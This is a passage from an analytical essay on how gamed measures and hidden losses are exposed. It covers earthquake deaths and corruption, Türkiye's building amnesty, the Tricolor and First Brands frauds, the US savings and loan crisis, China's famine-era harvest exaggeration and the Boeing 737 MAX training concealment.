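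The 83% figure does not mean that corruption caused 83% of the deaths. Ambraseys and Bilham accept that their correlation cannot fully separate corruption from poverty, and they state that the figures have no predictive value. The index measures perceptions of corruption, and because it began only in 1995, they assumed that earlier levels of corruption were similar. That assumption matters because a building's strength depends on how corrupt the inspectors were when it went up, perhaps decades before it fell. The percentage also does not account for where people live. If most of the people exposed to strong earthquakes live in unusually corrupt countries, most of the deaths would occur there even if corruption had no effect on buildings.

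Japan is an exception, since it is rich and has little corruption yet had many deaths. Ambraseys and Bilham attribute them to buildings in Kobe that predated the country's earthquake code. Nobody had gamed anything in those cases. A collapse shows that a building was weak, but investigators still have to find out whether somebody cheated.

### Building amnesties in Türkiye

Türkiye had a clear warning in 1999, when an earthquake near İzmit killed around 18,000 people. According to the European Geosciences Union, half of all the structures in the damage zone violated building regulations. The earthquake exposed the problem, but many weak buildings elsewhere in the country remained standing, unchanged.

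In 2018 Turkey's government offered an amnesty to owners whose buildings broke planning or construction rules. An owner who declared the building and paid a fee received a certificate that made it legal. The state did not check whether the building could withstand an earthquake, and left that responsibility with the owner. On 6 February 2023 two very large earthquakes struck southern Turkey and killed more than 50,000 people there.

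The amnesty was gaming in the sense used here, even though it was public and lawful, because it raised the number of legal buildings without making any of them stronger. It probably also removed a warning. Before 2018, a buyer or tenant could tell from a missing permit that nobody had approved the structure, but afterwards the same structure had an official certificate.

The number of deaths the amnesty caused is harder to estimate. Counting the certified buildings that collapsed would not be enough, because they already existed in 2018 and most would probably have been there in 2023 without the amnesty. The amnesty caused deaths where an owner would otherwise have strengthened or demolished a building, or where builders cut corners because they expected a future amnesty. To measure the first effect, researchers would have to compare certified buildings with similar uncertified ones on the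 same ground. The second effect would be spread across every building put up in expectation of an amnesty, including many that have not yet been through an earthquake.

### Running out of new money

Some gaming needs a constant supply of cash. If a business owes more than it can earn, it can pay its old creditors with money from new ones, and for as long as everyone gets paid on time the accounts look healthy. It fails in the first period in which

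cash in hand + new money + genuine income < payments due

Bernard Madoff's investment fraud ended this way in December 2008, when customers asked for far more than he had.

The inequality explains why such schemes seldom last indefinitely, even when nobody suspects them. Suppose a scheme owes its savers $100 million, promises them 10% a year and earns nothing. Each year the savers withdraw 15% of what they think they own. In the first year the scheme needs $15 million of new deposits to cover the withdrawals. By the end of that year the savers think they own $110 million, so in the second year it needs $16.5 million. New deposits have to grow by 10% a year to keep the scheme going, which means they have to nearly double in seven years.

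The operator has some control over the delay. Better terms attract new money, and a plausible excuse may persuade an old creditor to wait. Genuine income also helps, so a scheme inside a real business can last longer than a pure fraud. But the operator has very little protection against doubt. If suspicious lenders stop lending, incoming cash falls at once, whether or not they can prove anything.

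### Tricolor and First Brands

Tricolor and First Brands, two American companies in the car trade, went bankrupt 18 days apart in September 2025. Tricolor sold used cars and lent to buyers with weak credit, while First Brands sold parts such as brakes and wipers. Both had borrowed heavily against assets that a lender cannot easily inspect. Tricolor's were mainly its customers' car loans, and First Brands' included inventory and unpaid invoices. The lenders relied on reported collateral as a proxy for whether the real collateral would cover the debt.

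Some of the Tricolor case is no longer in dispute. The company filed for liquidation on 10 September 2025. Its former chief financial officer, Jerome Kollar, and a former finance executive, Ameryn Seibold, pleaded guilty to fraud that December, according to *CEO, CFO, COO Charged In Connection With Billion-Dollar Collapse Of Tricolor Auto* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2025). The former chief operating officer has since pleaded guilty too, according to Law360's *Tricolor's Ex-COO Cops To Fraud Charges Tied To Collapse*. A forensic firm working for the bankruptcy trustee concluded that Tricolor had overstated its collateral by at least $675 million, according to an SEC complaint cited in *SEC accuses Tricolor executives of hiding $800 million collateral hole* (Romero, 2026).

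The remaining claims are allegations. Prosecutors say the fraud began around 2018 under the direction of the founder and chief executive, Daniel Chu. They allege that Tricolor pledged the same loans to several lenders at once and altered the records of nearly worthless loans to make them look acceptable. By August 2025, they say, it had pledged $2.2 billion of collateral but had only $1.4 billion. The SEC sued Chu, Kollar and Seibold on 18 August 2026 and says investors are still owed about $945 million (Pape, 2026, *SEC sues three ex-Tricolor executives over bond fraud*). A judge has refused to dismiss the lead criminal charge against Chu (Law360, *Tricolor Founder Can't Ax 'Infrequently Charged' Lead Count*). Chu was still contesting the case in September 2026, when he asked the court to exclude evidence from searches of his communications (Law360, *Ex-Tricolor CEO Says Feds Botched Warrants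 In Fraud Case*).

First Brands filed for bankruptcy on 28 September 2025 with $12 million in its corporate bank accounts and more than $9 billion in liabilities. More than $2 billion was unaccounted for at the time, according to CBS News' *First Brands founder Patrick James and brother Edward indicted on fraud charges*. In *First Brands Executives Charged With Multibillion-Dollar Fraud* (2026), the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, alleges that the founder, Patrick James, and his brother Edward ran several frauds from about 2018. Employees allegedly invented or inflated invoices, pledged the same collateral two or three times, and kept private files comparing the true accounts with the false ones. A senior tax investigator compared the company to a Ponzi scheme that used new loans to repay old lenders. At least one former executive, Peter Andrew Brumbergs, has pleaded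 guilty.

The brothers pleaded not guilty in February 2026, and the judge set a trial for 13 July, according to Bloomberg Law's *First Brands Founder James Pleads Not Guilty to Fraud* (2026). Law360's *First Brands Judge Rejects Ch. 11 Plan, Turns Case To Ch. 7* reports that a bankruptcy judge in Texas rejected the company's reorganisation plan, which relied on winning future lawsuits to pay some of the bills, and ordered a liquidation.

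If the prosecutors have the dates right, both schemes lasted about seven years, compared with a median of 12 months for the frauds in the ACFE's survey. Both ended when the companies could no longer raise money. In 2025, First Brands failed to refinance its debt or find a buyer because it could not supply the financial details the other parties wanted. Tricolor's lenders began asking about discrepancies in its loan data that summer, and within weeks it could no longer borrow.

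Neither company perfectly fits the definition of exposure by collapse, since lenders had noticed something wrong before the end. But doubt and collapse are hard to separate in a scheme that depends on new money, because doubt cuts off the money. Fairly simple checks could have ended either scheme earlier. In a recorded call that prosecutors quote, Chu allegedly admitted that it would be a problem if an auditor asked to see particular loans on a screen. A lender who had made that check in 2019 would have been in the same position as the investor who can see a fund's holdings.

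### Why exposures come together

*Booms, Busts, and Fraud* (Povel, Singh and Winton, 2007) showed that fraud can flourish in booms and come to light in busts even if everyone is perfectly rational. Many people believe fraud follows this pattern, and the usual explanation is that investors get carried away.

In the model, some companies have good projects and others have bad ones. Investors see a sometimes inaccurate public report on each company and can pay to investigate further. The manager of a company with a bad project can commit fraud, at some cost, to improve the report. Whether the fraud is worthwhile depends on which companies investors investigate.

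In bad times investors think many companies are bad, so they investigate even those with good reports, and faking one gains a company little. In fairly good times they trust good reports and investigate only the companies with bad ones, which gives a bad company a strong reason to fake a good report. If investors are extremely optimistic, they fund even companies with bad reports, so a bad company doesn't need to cheat. Fraud therefore peaks when times are good but not spectacular. Povel and colleagues think this is why the late 1990s produced large frauds at telecoms companies such as WorldCom and Global Crossing but few at internet companies, which investors were even more enthusiastic about. They chose this comparison after the event, so it is only a weak test of the model.

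A simplified example shows why the end of a boom surprises investors. Suppose funding a bad company loses $10 million and investigating one costs $500,000. Investigating is worth the money only if the chance that the company is bad exceeds 5%. During the boom, investors believe that 3% of companies with good reports are bad, so they don't investigate. Then conditions worsen and the true share rises to 20%. Investors can't observe this directly, so for a while they still believe 3% and don't investigate, and faking still works for the growing number of bad companies. When those companies start to fail, investors discover far more fraud than they expected.

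Cheaper investigation can give companies more reason to fake their reports. It encourages investors to look hard at every company with a bad report, which makes a good report more valuable to a company with something to hide. Stricter disclosure can have the same effect if it makes investors trust the reports more without making them harder to fake. Similarly, the AAA mortgage ratings were worth gaming because regulators and investors trusted them.

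The model explains why people commit more fraud in good times, but a bust also exposes fraud that would otherwise have stayed hidden. Lenders become cautious and savers need their cash, so new money falls and payments due rise for every scheme at once. Busts also bring the market falls that ruin Foster and Young's imitators. People search harder after a scandal, as they did at Arthur Andersen's former clients. A wave of discoveries during a recession is poor evidence of how much fraud the preceding boom produced, because some of the fraud discovered may be years older and some may have surfaced only because people were looking.

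Losses from gamed measures tend to arrive when people are least able to absorb them. A bank that loses $50 million to a dishonest borrower in a good year can cover it from profits or raise new capital. In a bust, honest borrowers are defaulting too, the bank's investors are short of money, and other banks are trying to sell the same kinds of assets. Earthquakes don't follow the business cycle, but they also concentrate losses. A single earthquake tests every building in a city within about a minute, including the hospitals that would have to treat the injured.

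## How hidden losses grow during the delay

A loss found five years late may cost no more than if it had been found at once, or it may cost many times as much, depending on what the people hiding it do in the meantime.

### Fixed, steady and accelerating losses

Suppose three people each hide a loss of $10 million at the end of year 1. A charity's treasurer has stolen the money and never steals again. A bank's loan officer, whose pay depends on the number of loans approved, has made bad loans that will lose $10 million, and makes as many more every year. A trader has lost $10 million of an employer's money and tries to win it back before anyone notices. Each year the trader bets an amount equal to the hidden loss, at even odds, so the bet either erases the loss or doubles it.

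| Discovery at the end of | Treasurer | Loan officer | Trader, if every bet fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Year 2 | $10 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| Year 3 | $10 million | $30 million | $40 million |
| Year 4 | $10 million | $40 million | $80 million |
| Year 5 | $10 million | $50 million | $160 million |

The treasurer's loss is fixed, so delay adds only interest. The loan officer's loss grows in proportion to the number of new bad loans, which is why the volume of work that AI systems do could matter. The trader's loss accelerates, but the table shows only the unluckiest trader. One trader in 16 loses four even bets in a row and ends up losing $160 million. The other 15 win eventually, and nobody hears of them. The average loss is therefore $10 million per trader, so on average the bets cost the employer nothing extra.

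Delay raises the trader's average loss only if the bets lose money on average. If each bet has a 40% chance of winning, the average hidden loss grows by 20% a year and reaches about $21 million by year 5. Someone who studied only the exposed cases would still overestimate the cost of delay, because the traders who recovered would be missing. The ACFE's figures, in which longer frauds cost more, also cover only exposed cases, and they are consistent with both the loan officer's case and the trader's.

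In *The Great Crash, 1929* (1955), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith used the word "bezzle" for the stock of undiscovered embezzlement. Suppose a treasurer steals $10 million from a charity. Until someone discovers the theft, the treasurer has the money and the charity believes it still does. Between them they feel $10 million richer than they are, and both may spend accordingly. Galbraith thought the bezzle grew in good times, when people are trusting and money is plentiful, and shrank in a depression, when they check their accounts. The idea also applies to losses that involve no theft. When an insolvent bank lends to a developer who builds offices that nobody wants, the builders get paid and the savers think their deposits are safely invested, so few people have a reason to look for the loss.

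### How insolvent lenders came to look solvent

The American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s is probably the best case for measuring the cost of delay, because economists could value the same lenders at different dates. Savings and loan associations, or *thrifts*, took deposits that savers could withdraw fairly soon and lent the money as long-term, fixed-rate mortgages. The Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC), a government insurer, guaranteed the deposits. Short-term interest rates then soared, passing 16% on three-month government debt in May 1981, and thrifts had to pay savers more than their old mortgages earned.

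*The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a history by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), reports that 415 thrifts with $220 billion of assets were insolvent at the end of 1982. The Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC) had reserves of $6.3 billion.

The proxy was a thrift's reported net worth, meaning what it owned minus what it owed. It stood in for whether the thrift could repay its depositors without help. The Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which regulated thrifts and ran FSLIC, lowered the minimum net worth from 5% to 4% in November 1980 and to 3% in January 1982. It also changed how thrifts calculated net worth. A thrift that sold mortgages at a loss could spread the loss over ten years and list the remainder as an asset. It could also count a rise in the value of its offices toward its net worth.

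The most far-reaching change concerned mergers. Suppose a healthy thrift takes over a failed one whose only asset is a $100,000 mortgage paying 8%. At 1982 interest rates the mortgage is worth $80,000, but the failed thrift owes its depositors $100,000. The buyer records the $20,000 gap as an asset called *goodwill*, which it writes off as an expense over several years. It also records the mortgage's gradual return to $100,000 as income, usually over about ten years. If it writes off the goodwill over ten years too, the income and the expense are both $2,000 a year and cancel out. From July 1982 the Bank Board let thrifts write off goodwill over as many as 40 years. Over 40 years the expense was only $500 a year, so the buyer could report a profit of $1,500 a year from the takeover for the first decade. By the end of 1983, goodwill made up 67% of the industry's reported capital.

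The regulators themselves gamed the measure, and they did it openly, as the Turkish government later did with its building amnesty. They did it because FSLIC could not afford to close so many thrifts, the Reagan administration opposed spending cash on them, and many officials expected interest rates to fall and rescue them. But the Bank Board's powers to act against a thrift depended on the reported figure, so the new rules also limited its own ability to act. At the end of 1984, 695 thrifts with $360 billion of assets were insolvent excluding goodwill and similar items, but only 71, with $14.8 billion of assets, were insolvent under the Bank Board's rules.

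### Why insolvent owners gambled

Suppose a thrift owes its depositors $100 million and has assets of $95 million. If it closes, the owner gets nothing and the insurer pays the missing $5 million. A developer offers the thrift a project that needs $20 million. The project has a 30% chance of doubling the money and a 70% chance of losing all of it, so on average it loses $8 million.

If the project succeeds, the thrift has $115 million and the owner is worth $15 million. If it fails, the thrift has $75 million and the owner still has nothing. The owner therefore gains $4.5 million on average from a bad investment, while the insurer's average loss rises from $5 million to $17.5 million (70% of $25 million).

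The owner of a healthy thrift with $120 million of assets would refuse the same project, because it would reduce the owner's $20 million stake to $12 million on average.

Savers had little reason to object, since Congress had raised the insurance limit from $40,000 to $100,000 per account in 1980. An insolvent thrift could attract deposits nationwide just by offering a slightly higher rate. Congress and several states also let thrifts move beyond home mortgages into riskier lending. Between the end of 1982 and the end of 1985, the industry's assets grew 56%, compared with about 24% at banks. Empire Savings of Mesquite, Texas, grew from about $13 million to more than $300 million between 1981 and 1983, and failed in March 1984.

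Making new loans also improved a thrift's accounts. In an FDIC example, a developer wants to borrow $1 million for two years at 12% interest with a 4% fee. The thrift lends $1.28 million and keeps $280,000 to cover the interest and the fee. The developer has paid nothing, yet the thrift receives every payment on time and can report the $40,000 fee as income immediately. A thrift that made enough new loans could hide the losses on its old ones. This resembles schemes that repay old lenders with new loans, except that a government guarantee kept the new money coming.

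Outright fraud caused less of the loss than the press suggested. Thomson (1993), in *The Cost of Buying Time*, attributes about 10% of the cost of dealing with failed thrifts to fraud. Most of the rest arose without crime, from owners who had little of their own money at risk and accounts that let them keep borrowing.

Hidden losses can also spread beyond the lenders hiding them, so gambling by insolvent owners is only part of the explanation. *Does Going Easy on Distressed Banks Help the Macroeconomy?* (Hundtofte, 2017) compares states where regulators left many weak lenders open with states where they left fewer. To separate the effect of leniency from that of the local economy, it uses the fact that some states had created charters for savings banks in the nineteenth century. The better-funded FDIC insured those banks, so these states tended to receive less leniency in the 1980s. More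 leniency brought a property boom while it lasted, followed by a larger bust and a cumulative fall of more than 3% in real output. Risky lending also increased at neighbouring banks that were not short of capital, which may have copied their rivals or simply believed in the boom.

### Official recognition

Economists knew about the insolvency years before the government admitted it. In 1985 Edward Kane, an economist who later studied the cost of the delay, published an estimate that the thrifts FSLIC insured had been about $100 billion short by 1982. Congress first authorised new money in 1987, but the $10.8 billion it provided was far too little. It accepted that FSLIC could not recover only in August 1989, when it passed a law that abolished the insurer and provided $50 billion to close insolvent thrifts. Both parties had nearly ignored the problem in the 1988 presidential campaign, partly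 because both were open to blame.

About seven years therefore passed between insolvency and full official recognition. Better measurement would not have shortened the delay much, since figures for net worth without goodwill were already available. The crisis counts as exposure by collapse because officials ignored the earlier warnings until FSLIC itself ran out of money.

### Estimates of what the delay cost

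The FDIC puts the final cost at about $160 billion, and cites an official commission's estimate that closing the insolvent thrifts in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion. The sixfold difference is not a reliable measure of how much delay increased the loss, because the $25 billion covers only thrifts that were already insolvent on paper and assumes they were short by 10% of their assets. The two sums are also in different years' dollars.

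Philip Bartholomew of the Congressional Budget Office made a more careful comparison in 1991. He took 1,130 thrifts that the government had closed or otherwise dealt with since 1980, or expected to deal with in 1991, and put their total cost at $127 billion in 1990 dollars. He then used a statistical model to estimate what each would have cost if the government had acted when it first became insolvent. *Budget Office took pains in estimating bailout*, a letter in American Banker defending the study, gives that estimate as $61 billion, which leaves $66 billion as the cost of delay.

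On average these thrifts had been insolvent for more than three years. Thrifts closed in 1981 had been insolvent for about five months and cost 5.5 cents per dollar of assets to close, while those closed in 1987 had been insolvent for three years and cost 34.8 cents. Thomson cites an earlier paper that Bartholomew wrote with James Barth and Michael Bradley, which found that the number of months a thrift had been insolvent was the most significant determinant of the cost of closing it. This is good evidence that late closures were expensive, but weaker evidence that the delay caused the higher costs. If regulators with little money dealt with the easy cases first, the long-insolvent thrifts may have been in worse shape from the start.

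Bartholomew's sample also consists almost entirely of failures, so it largely omits insolvent thrifts that recovered. The Budget Office replied that about 345 thrifts still open and solvent in 1991 had been insolvent at some point in the 1980s. It expected 70% of them to fail eventually, and accounting for the rest lowered the estimate by only $1.5 billion.

To avoid choosing thrifts by how they turned out, DeGennaro and Thomson (1992), in *Capital Forbearance and Thrifts*, selected the 996 that failed to meet the capital standard at the end of 1979, before anyone knew which would recover. These were nearly a quarter of the industry. Removing those that closed or merged in 1980 left 952. They estimated the market value of each thrift's loans and deposits, and calculated that dealing with all 952 in 1980 would have cost $8.36 billion. By July 1992, 186 were still independent and 205 had merged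 into surviving thrifts or banks. The government had closed 361 directly, at a cost of $49.7 billion.

A dollar paid in 1990 costs the government less than a dollar paid in 1980, because it could have invested the money for ten years. Discounted to 1980, the $49.7 billion comes to $20.34 billion, more than twice the cost of acting early. This comparison leaves out another 171 thrifts that merged into others that later closed.

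The result depends heavily on the assumption that legal and administrative work would have cost only 0.5% of the thrifts' assets. Kane and Yu (1994), in *How Much Did Capital Forbearance Add to the Tab for the FSLIC Mess?*, consider that implausibly low because it leaves out lawsuits and forced sales at poor prices, and they use 9% in one of their own calculations. The 952 thrifts had assets of about $140 billion, so at 9% acting in 1980 would have cost roughly $20 billion, and the apparent saving nearly vanishes. Thomson thought the figure behind the 9% was far too high and calculated 3.5% from the FDIC's own expenses. At that rate, acting early would have cost about $12.5 billion and still looks considerably cheaper than waiting.

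Kane and Yu also valued the whole industry each year from 1985 to 1989 to test whether the position kept getting worse. The combined shortfall of the insolvent thrifts rose from $31.8 billion in 1985 to $50.7 billion in 1988, then fell to $43.1 billion in 1989 after a burst of closures.

They argue that these figures understate the cost. By leaving insolvent thrifts open, FSLIC was in effect supplying the capital that the owners lacked, and a private investor would have demanded a return for that. The forgone return is an *opportunity cost*, the value of what someone gave up. Adding it at 20% a year from 1986 brings the 1989 total to about $80 billion. Much of the increase comes from the choice of 20%, and the government would not have earned that return by closing the thrifts.

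Kane and Yu conclude that delay was costly on average, but not in every year. In 1987, more thrifts recovered from insolvency (367) than became insolvent (128), though the reverse was true in the other three years. In two of the four years they tested, waiting one more year would have cut the cost of dealing with thrifts that were already insolvent.

### The case for waiting

Some economists thought the delay had paid off. George Benston and Mike Carhill argued in *FSLIC forbearance and the thrift debacle* (1992) that leniency was not especially costly. Kane and Yu say this argument rests mainly on evidence that many troubled thrifts chose not to take excessive risks. If most owners did not gamble, then most hidden losses did not grow faster and faster, and falling interest rates could gradually reverse them.

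Some lenders did recover. A government study followed 222 thrifts that were insolvent under ordinary accounting rules at the end of 1982. By September 1986, 65 were solvent again, 80 were still open and insolvent, and 77 had merged, closed or needed help.

The choice of starting date matters even more. Kane's estimate of $100 billion for 1982 is about $135 billion in 1990 dollars, more than the $127 billion Bartholomew counted for the thrifts in his study. On that comparison, delay added nothing to the cost of those thrifts. Benston, Carhill and Olasov (1991), in *The Failure and Survival of Thrifts*, warned that the early estimates might be too high because they valued mortgages at interest rates the industry and its regulators expected to fall.

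But taxpayers eventually paid for a different loss from the one in 1982. Interest rates fell after 1982 and restored much of the value of the old mortgages, but new losses used up this large, lucky gain. By 1987 nearly all the remaining problems came from bad loans and investments, especially in property. This counts against Benston and Carhill's conclusion, though it doesn't show how much of the bad lending came from desperate owners and how much from the collapse in oil prices, which ruined property markets in Texas and nearby states.

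The government could also have closed a thrift in 1982 without selling its mortgages at the bottom of the market. DeGennaro and Thomson point out that it could have taken over an insolvent thrift, kept the mortgages and sold the business after rates fell. Under the policy it chose, taxpayers bore the losses of the thrifts that failed, while private owners kept most of the gains at those that recovered.

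### Closing lenders in time

Delay probably did most of its damage where insolvent lenders were free to grow, rather than through time alone. Mutual savings banks had much the same mismatch between long mortgages and short deposits, and their insurer, the FDIC, also gave some of them time to recover. But the FDIC had the money to close the failing ones and limited the growth of the others, and savings bank failures cost far less. This account is the FDIC's praise of its own work, and savings banks operated in fewer states, so they may also have had better luck with local property.

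A 1991 law requires American regulators to intervene promptly when a bank or thrift runs short of capital, without waiting for it to run out of cash. The thrift crisis supports the rule, even if nobody can say whether delay cost $66 billion or much less. But the rule relies on measured capital, so a regulator who accepts inflated figures, as the Bank Board did in 1984, will still act too late.

We can learn little about gamed measures outside finance from the size of these losses. A thrift's loss could accelerate because the owner controlled other people's money, kept any winnings and left the losses to an insurer. The owner of a weak building has no such way to gamble, and the cost of the missing steel stays the same until an earthquake comes. But total losses can still grow, because a builder who isn't caught may leave steel out of the next ten buildings too.

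## Why a collapse is not always understood

A collapse stops the gaming only if people work out what caused it. If they blame something else, the gaming can continue and hidden losses keep growing in every similar case that has not yet collapsed. In China, officials went on reporting large harvests while a famine killed millions of people between 1959 and 1961. In 2018 a new Boeing airliner crashed off Indonesia, and airlines kept flying the same model until another crashed less than five months later.

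### What a correct diagnosis needs

After the cable snaps in the lift example, several things have to happen before anyone blames the inspector. Somebody has to notice that the brakes failed, and the investigators have to rule out bad luck and manufacturing faults. They need records, such as a diary showing that the inspector certified forty lifts in one afternoon. An assistant who knows that nobody tested the brakes has to be able to say so safely.

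The people who gamed the measure often control the records and the assistant's career. Rival explanations can also each be partly true. For example, a brake may be both badly made and never tested. Economists disagree about what the mortgage defaults exposed, even with plenty of data. Defendants in the Genoa bridge trial have blamed a hidden construction defect.

### Inflated harvests in China

In 1958 Mao Zedong, the leader of the Chinese Communist Party, launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China and greatly increase its harvests within a few years. The state had banned private trade in grain. It bought grain from the villages at prices it set, then used it to feed the cities and pay for imported machinery. Leaders in Beijing relied on reported harvests to judge how much food there was.

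Local officials competed to report extraordinary yields. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) describes a commune in Henan province that claimed about 15 tonnes of wheat per hectare in June 1958. By September, officials in Guangdong were claiming about 450 tonnes of rice per hectare. All 22 provinces with available figures exaggerated that year's harvest, by between 13% (Jilin) and 308% (Shandong). In November, after allowing for exaggeration, the vice-premier in charge of agriculture estimated the national harvest at 425 million tonnes and guaranteed at least 375 million, but the true figure was about 200 million.

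Leaders who believed in a surplus made the shortage worse. They cut the area sown with grain by about 10% in 1959 and took more grain from the villages. From 1958 the state based its demands on the harvest it expected instead of a fixed normal yield. If a county harvests 10,000 tonnes and the state takes 30%, the villagers keep 7,000. If the county's officials claim 20,000 tonnes, the state takes 6,000 and the villagers keep 4,000. In 1959 the national harvest fell by 15%, yet the state took at least 10% more grain than the year before and exported a record 4.16 million tonnes.

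Fan and colleagues estimate the excess deaths at about 4 million in 1959, 10 million in 1960 and 2 million in 1961. Other estimates of the total range from 16.5 million to 45 million.

### Who knew about the famine

Fan and colleagues inferred what officials in 1959 knew from what they did with the grain. Beijing decided how much grain left each province. From 1958, provincial officials decided how much of the rest went back to hungry villages. If both had known about the famine, both should have helped the worst-hit places. The table gives the researchers' estimates of how each responded to a poor harvest.

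| Year | Grain sent out of a province, per tonne of lost harvest | Grain returned to its villages, per tonne of lost harvest |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | 279 kg less | 219 kg more |
| 1956 | 292 kg less | 256 kg more |
| 1959 | no clear change | 149 kg more |
| 1960 | no clear change | 110 kg more |
| 1961 | 119 kg less | 49 kg more |

Beijing had eased its demands on provinces hit by floods in 1954 and 1956, but it gave no systematic help in the two worst years of the famine. Provincial officials did respond in those years. Fan and colleagues conclude that provincial officials knew about the famine but Beijing largely did not.

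This conclusion assumes that Beijing would have helped if it had known. The historian Zhou Xun rejects that assumption in *Re-examining the History of the Great Famine in China through Documentary Evidence* (2016). Zhou argues from party archives that the leaders knew the extent of the starvation and carried on because they thought deaths were necessary. In April 1958 the party's central office was already reporting severe food shortages in 16 provinces and regions. By mid-August nearly 24,000 people had died in and around Luliang county in Yunnan, where officials had been forcing villagers to build reservoirs on very little food since the winter. The province reported this to Beijing and blamed corrupt local officials. Mao called it "a good report" and said Yunnan had learned its lesson.

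The Luliang reply suggests a position between these two accounts. Mao knew that thousands had starved, but he accepted an explanation that cast no doubt on his policy or the national harvest figures. A leader can know about deaths in one county without realising that the country has half the grain its officials claim.

But Mao caused much of this ignorance himself. Bernstein's *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* (2006) reports that in late 1958 Mao condemned practices that were starving peasants, and recognised that political pressure on officials was a major cause. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Leap and the false reports at a party meeting in Lushan. Mao purged him and revived the Leap with a harsh new campaign against doubters.

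People lower down took greater risks and had less effect. Zhou found that the official who first reported deaths in Luliang was denounced for undermining the Leap. In Guizhou, a local party secretary ordered about 100 letters of complaint to be confiscated. One, addressed to Mao, described the starvation and the exaggerated harvests. Its writer was sentenced to hard labour.

China's leaders changed policy only after a disaster too large to hide. At least a million people died in Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan, between October 1959 and April 1960, and Mao heard about it in October 1960. He then asked his bodyguards to visit their home villages and tell him what they saw. China imported 5.8 million tonnes of grain in 1961, up from 66,000 the year before, and deaths fell sharply.

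### How much the false figures explain

Even honest reports might not have prevented the famine. In *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) found that provinces that grew more food per person had higher death rates during the famine, but not in other years. They blame quotas that the state set in advance and couldn't easily change.

Suppose planners expect one province to grow 300 kg of grain per person and another to grow 200 kg. To leave everyone 180 kg, they take 120 kg per person from the first and 20 kg from the second. Both harvests then turn out 20% smaller than expected. The first province grows 240 kg per person and keeps 120, while the second grows 160 kg and keeps 140. The province with the better harvest has less to eat even though nobody has lied.

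Meng and colleagues estimate that this mechanism explains 32 to 43% of the famine deaths. They also calculate that the villages as a whole kept enough of the 1959 harvest to provide about 2,300 calories per person per day, nearly three times what they think was needed to prevent mass death. If these figures are right, people starved because the remaining food was distributed so unevenly. Fan and colleagues reply that the quotas had been flexible in 1954 and 1956, and that false reports explain why they were rigid in 1959. The two mechanisms are compatible, since an inflated forecast makes a rigid quota more deadly.

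Fear probably made the reports less accurate. In 1957 the party had labelled about half a million people "rightists", many of them officials who had criticised its policies, and punished them severely. *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025) uses local histories to count the victims in about 1,400 counties. Counties with heavier purges were more likely to announce record yields in the national party newspaper, though this link is statistically fairly weak. They were also more likely to take so much grain that villagers were left with less than a subsistence ration. The predicted death rate in a famine year was 26 per thousand in a lightly purged county, with about 55 victims, and 28 per thousand in a heavily purged one, with about 226.

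Heavily purged counties may have differed in other ways, so He and Wu also compared counties on either side of a front line from the civil war of the 1940s. The Communists had captured the southern side later and went on to purge more people there. Deaths in 1960 were also higher there. Two earlier campaigns of repression, neither of which concerned grain policy, had no such effect.

The evidence about ambition is weaker. Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, reported that provinces took more grain when their leaders were alternate members of the party's Central Committee, who had more to gain from promotion than full members. They attributed about 17% of the excess death rate to political rank alone. In 2023 the editors of the *American Political Science Review*, which had published the article, warned that it may contain errors that make its core findings unreliable,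 and that the original data are unavailable. Kung (2014), in *The Emperor Strikes Back*, again found a gap between the two ranks by comparing officials close to the cut-off. Ambition may well have mattered, but the 17% figure is too doubtful to use.

### Blame on the weather

The Chinese government admitted at the time that the harvests of 1959 and 1960 were poor, but it denied there was a famine. It blamed bad weather and, later, corrupt local officials. In China, an accepted name for the period is still the "Three Years of Natural Disaster".

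One reason the weather explanation lasted is that it was partly true. Houser, Sands and Xiao (2005) compared population data across provinces and found that policy mattered more than weather overall, but that weather was also important, especially in very wet provinces. *The Great Leap Forward* (Li and Yang, 2005) attributes 61% of the fall in grain output to policy. Neither study could have been done in 1960, when Beijing had only the inflated harvest figures.

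Some accurate records survived because officials quietly kept them. According to Fan and colleagues, the director of the national statistics bureau had advised his provincial colleagues to report whatever pleased their leaders but to keep the genuine figures in case Beijing asked. The bureau recalculated the harvests after the famine. Death records were less reliable. In Taihe county, Anhui, more than 85,000 people died in 1960, but the local official reported 68,000.

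False reports delayed relief by about two years, while blaming the weather mostly delayed public understanding. Without admitting the main cause, Beijing reversed many of its policies in 1961 and cut its share of the harvest from almost 30% in 1960 to about 10% by 1965. Outsiders could not estimate the death toll with any confidence until China released new population data in the early 1980s. Zhou reports that the authorities closed many of the relevant archives again in 2012.

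### What regulators knew about the 737 MAX

Boeing wanted pilots of its older 737s to be able to fly the new 737 MAX after a short computer course, because airlines dislike paying for simulator training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required simulators, according to a 2020 report by the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decided how much training pilots needed. Its decision was a proxy for whether crews could handle the aircraft safely.

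The MAX had larger engines, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS that moved part of the tail to push the nose down. At first, MCAS was meant to act only in rare high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, including those shortly after take-off, and let it move the tail about four times as far. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time and could act again after the pilots had corrected it.

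In a court filing in January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had concealed this extension from the FAA group that set the training requirements. The group therefore removed MCAS from its final report in July 2017, and the manuals for US airlines did not explain it. Other Boeing employees had told the FAA staff who assessed the aircraft's design about the extension, but the group deciding on training did not know.

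On 29 October 2018 a MAX operated by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. The same thing had happened on the aircraft's previous flight. With the help of an extra pilot in the cockpit, that crew had switched off the motor that moved the tail and landed safely. But their log entry omitted the details that would have shown how serious the fault was.

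Several other explanations were partly correct. Indonesia's final report, a year later, listed nine contributing factors, including the design of MCAS, a badly calibrated sensor, poor maintenance records and the crew's handling of the emergency. In its early public comments, Boeing drew attention to the maintenance and the pilots.

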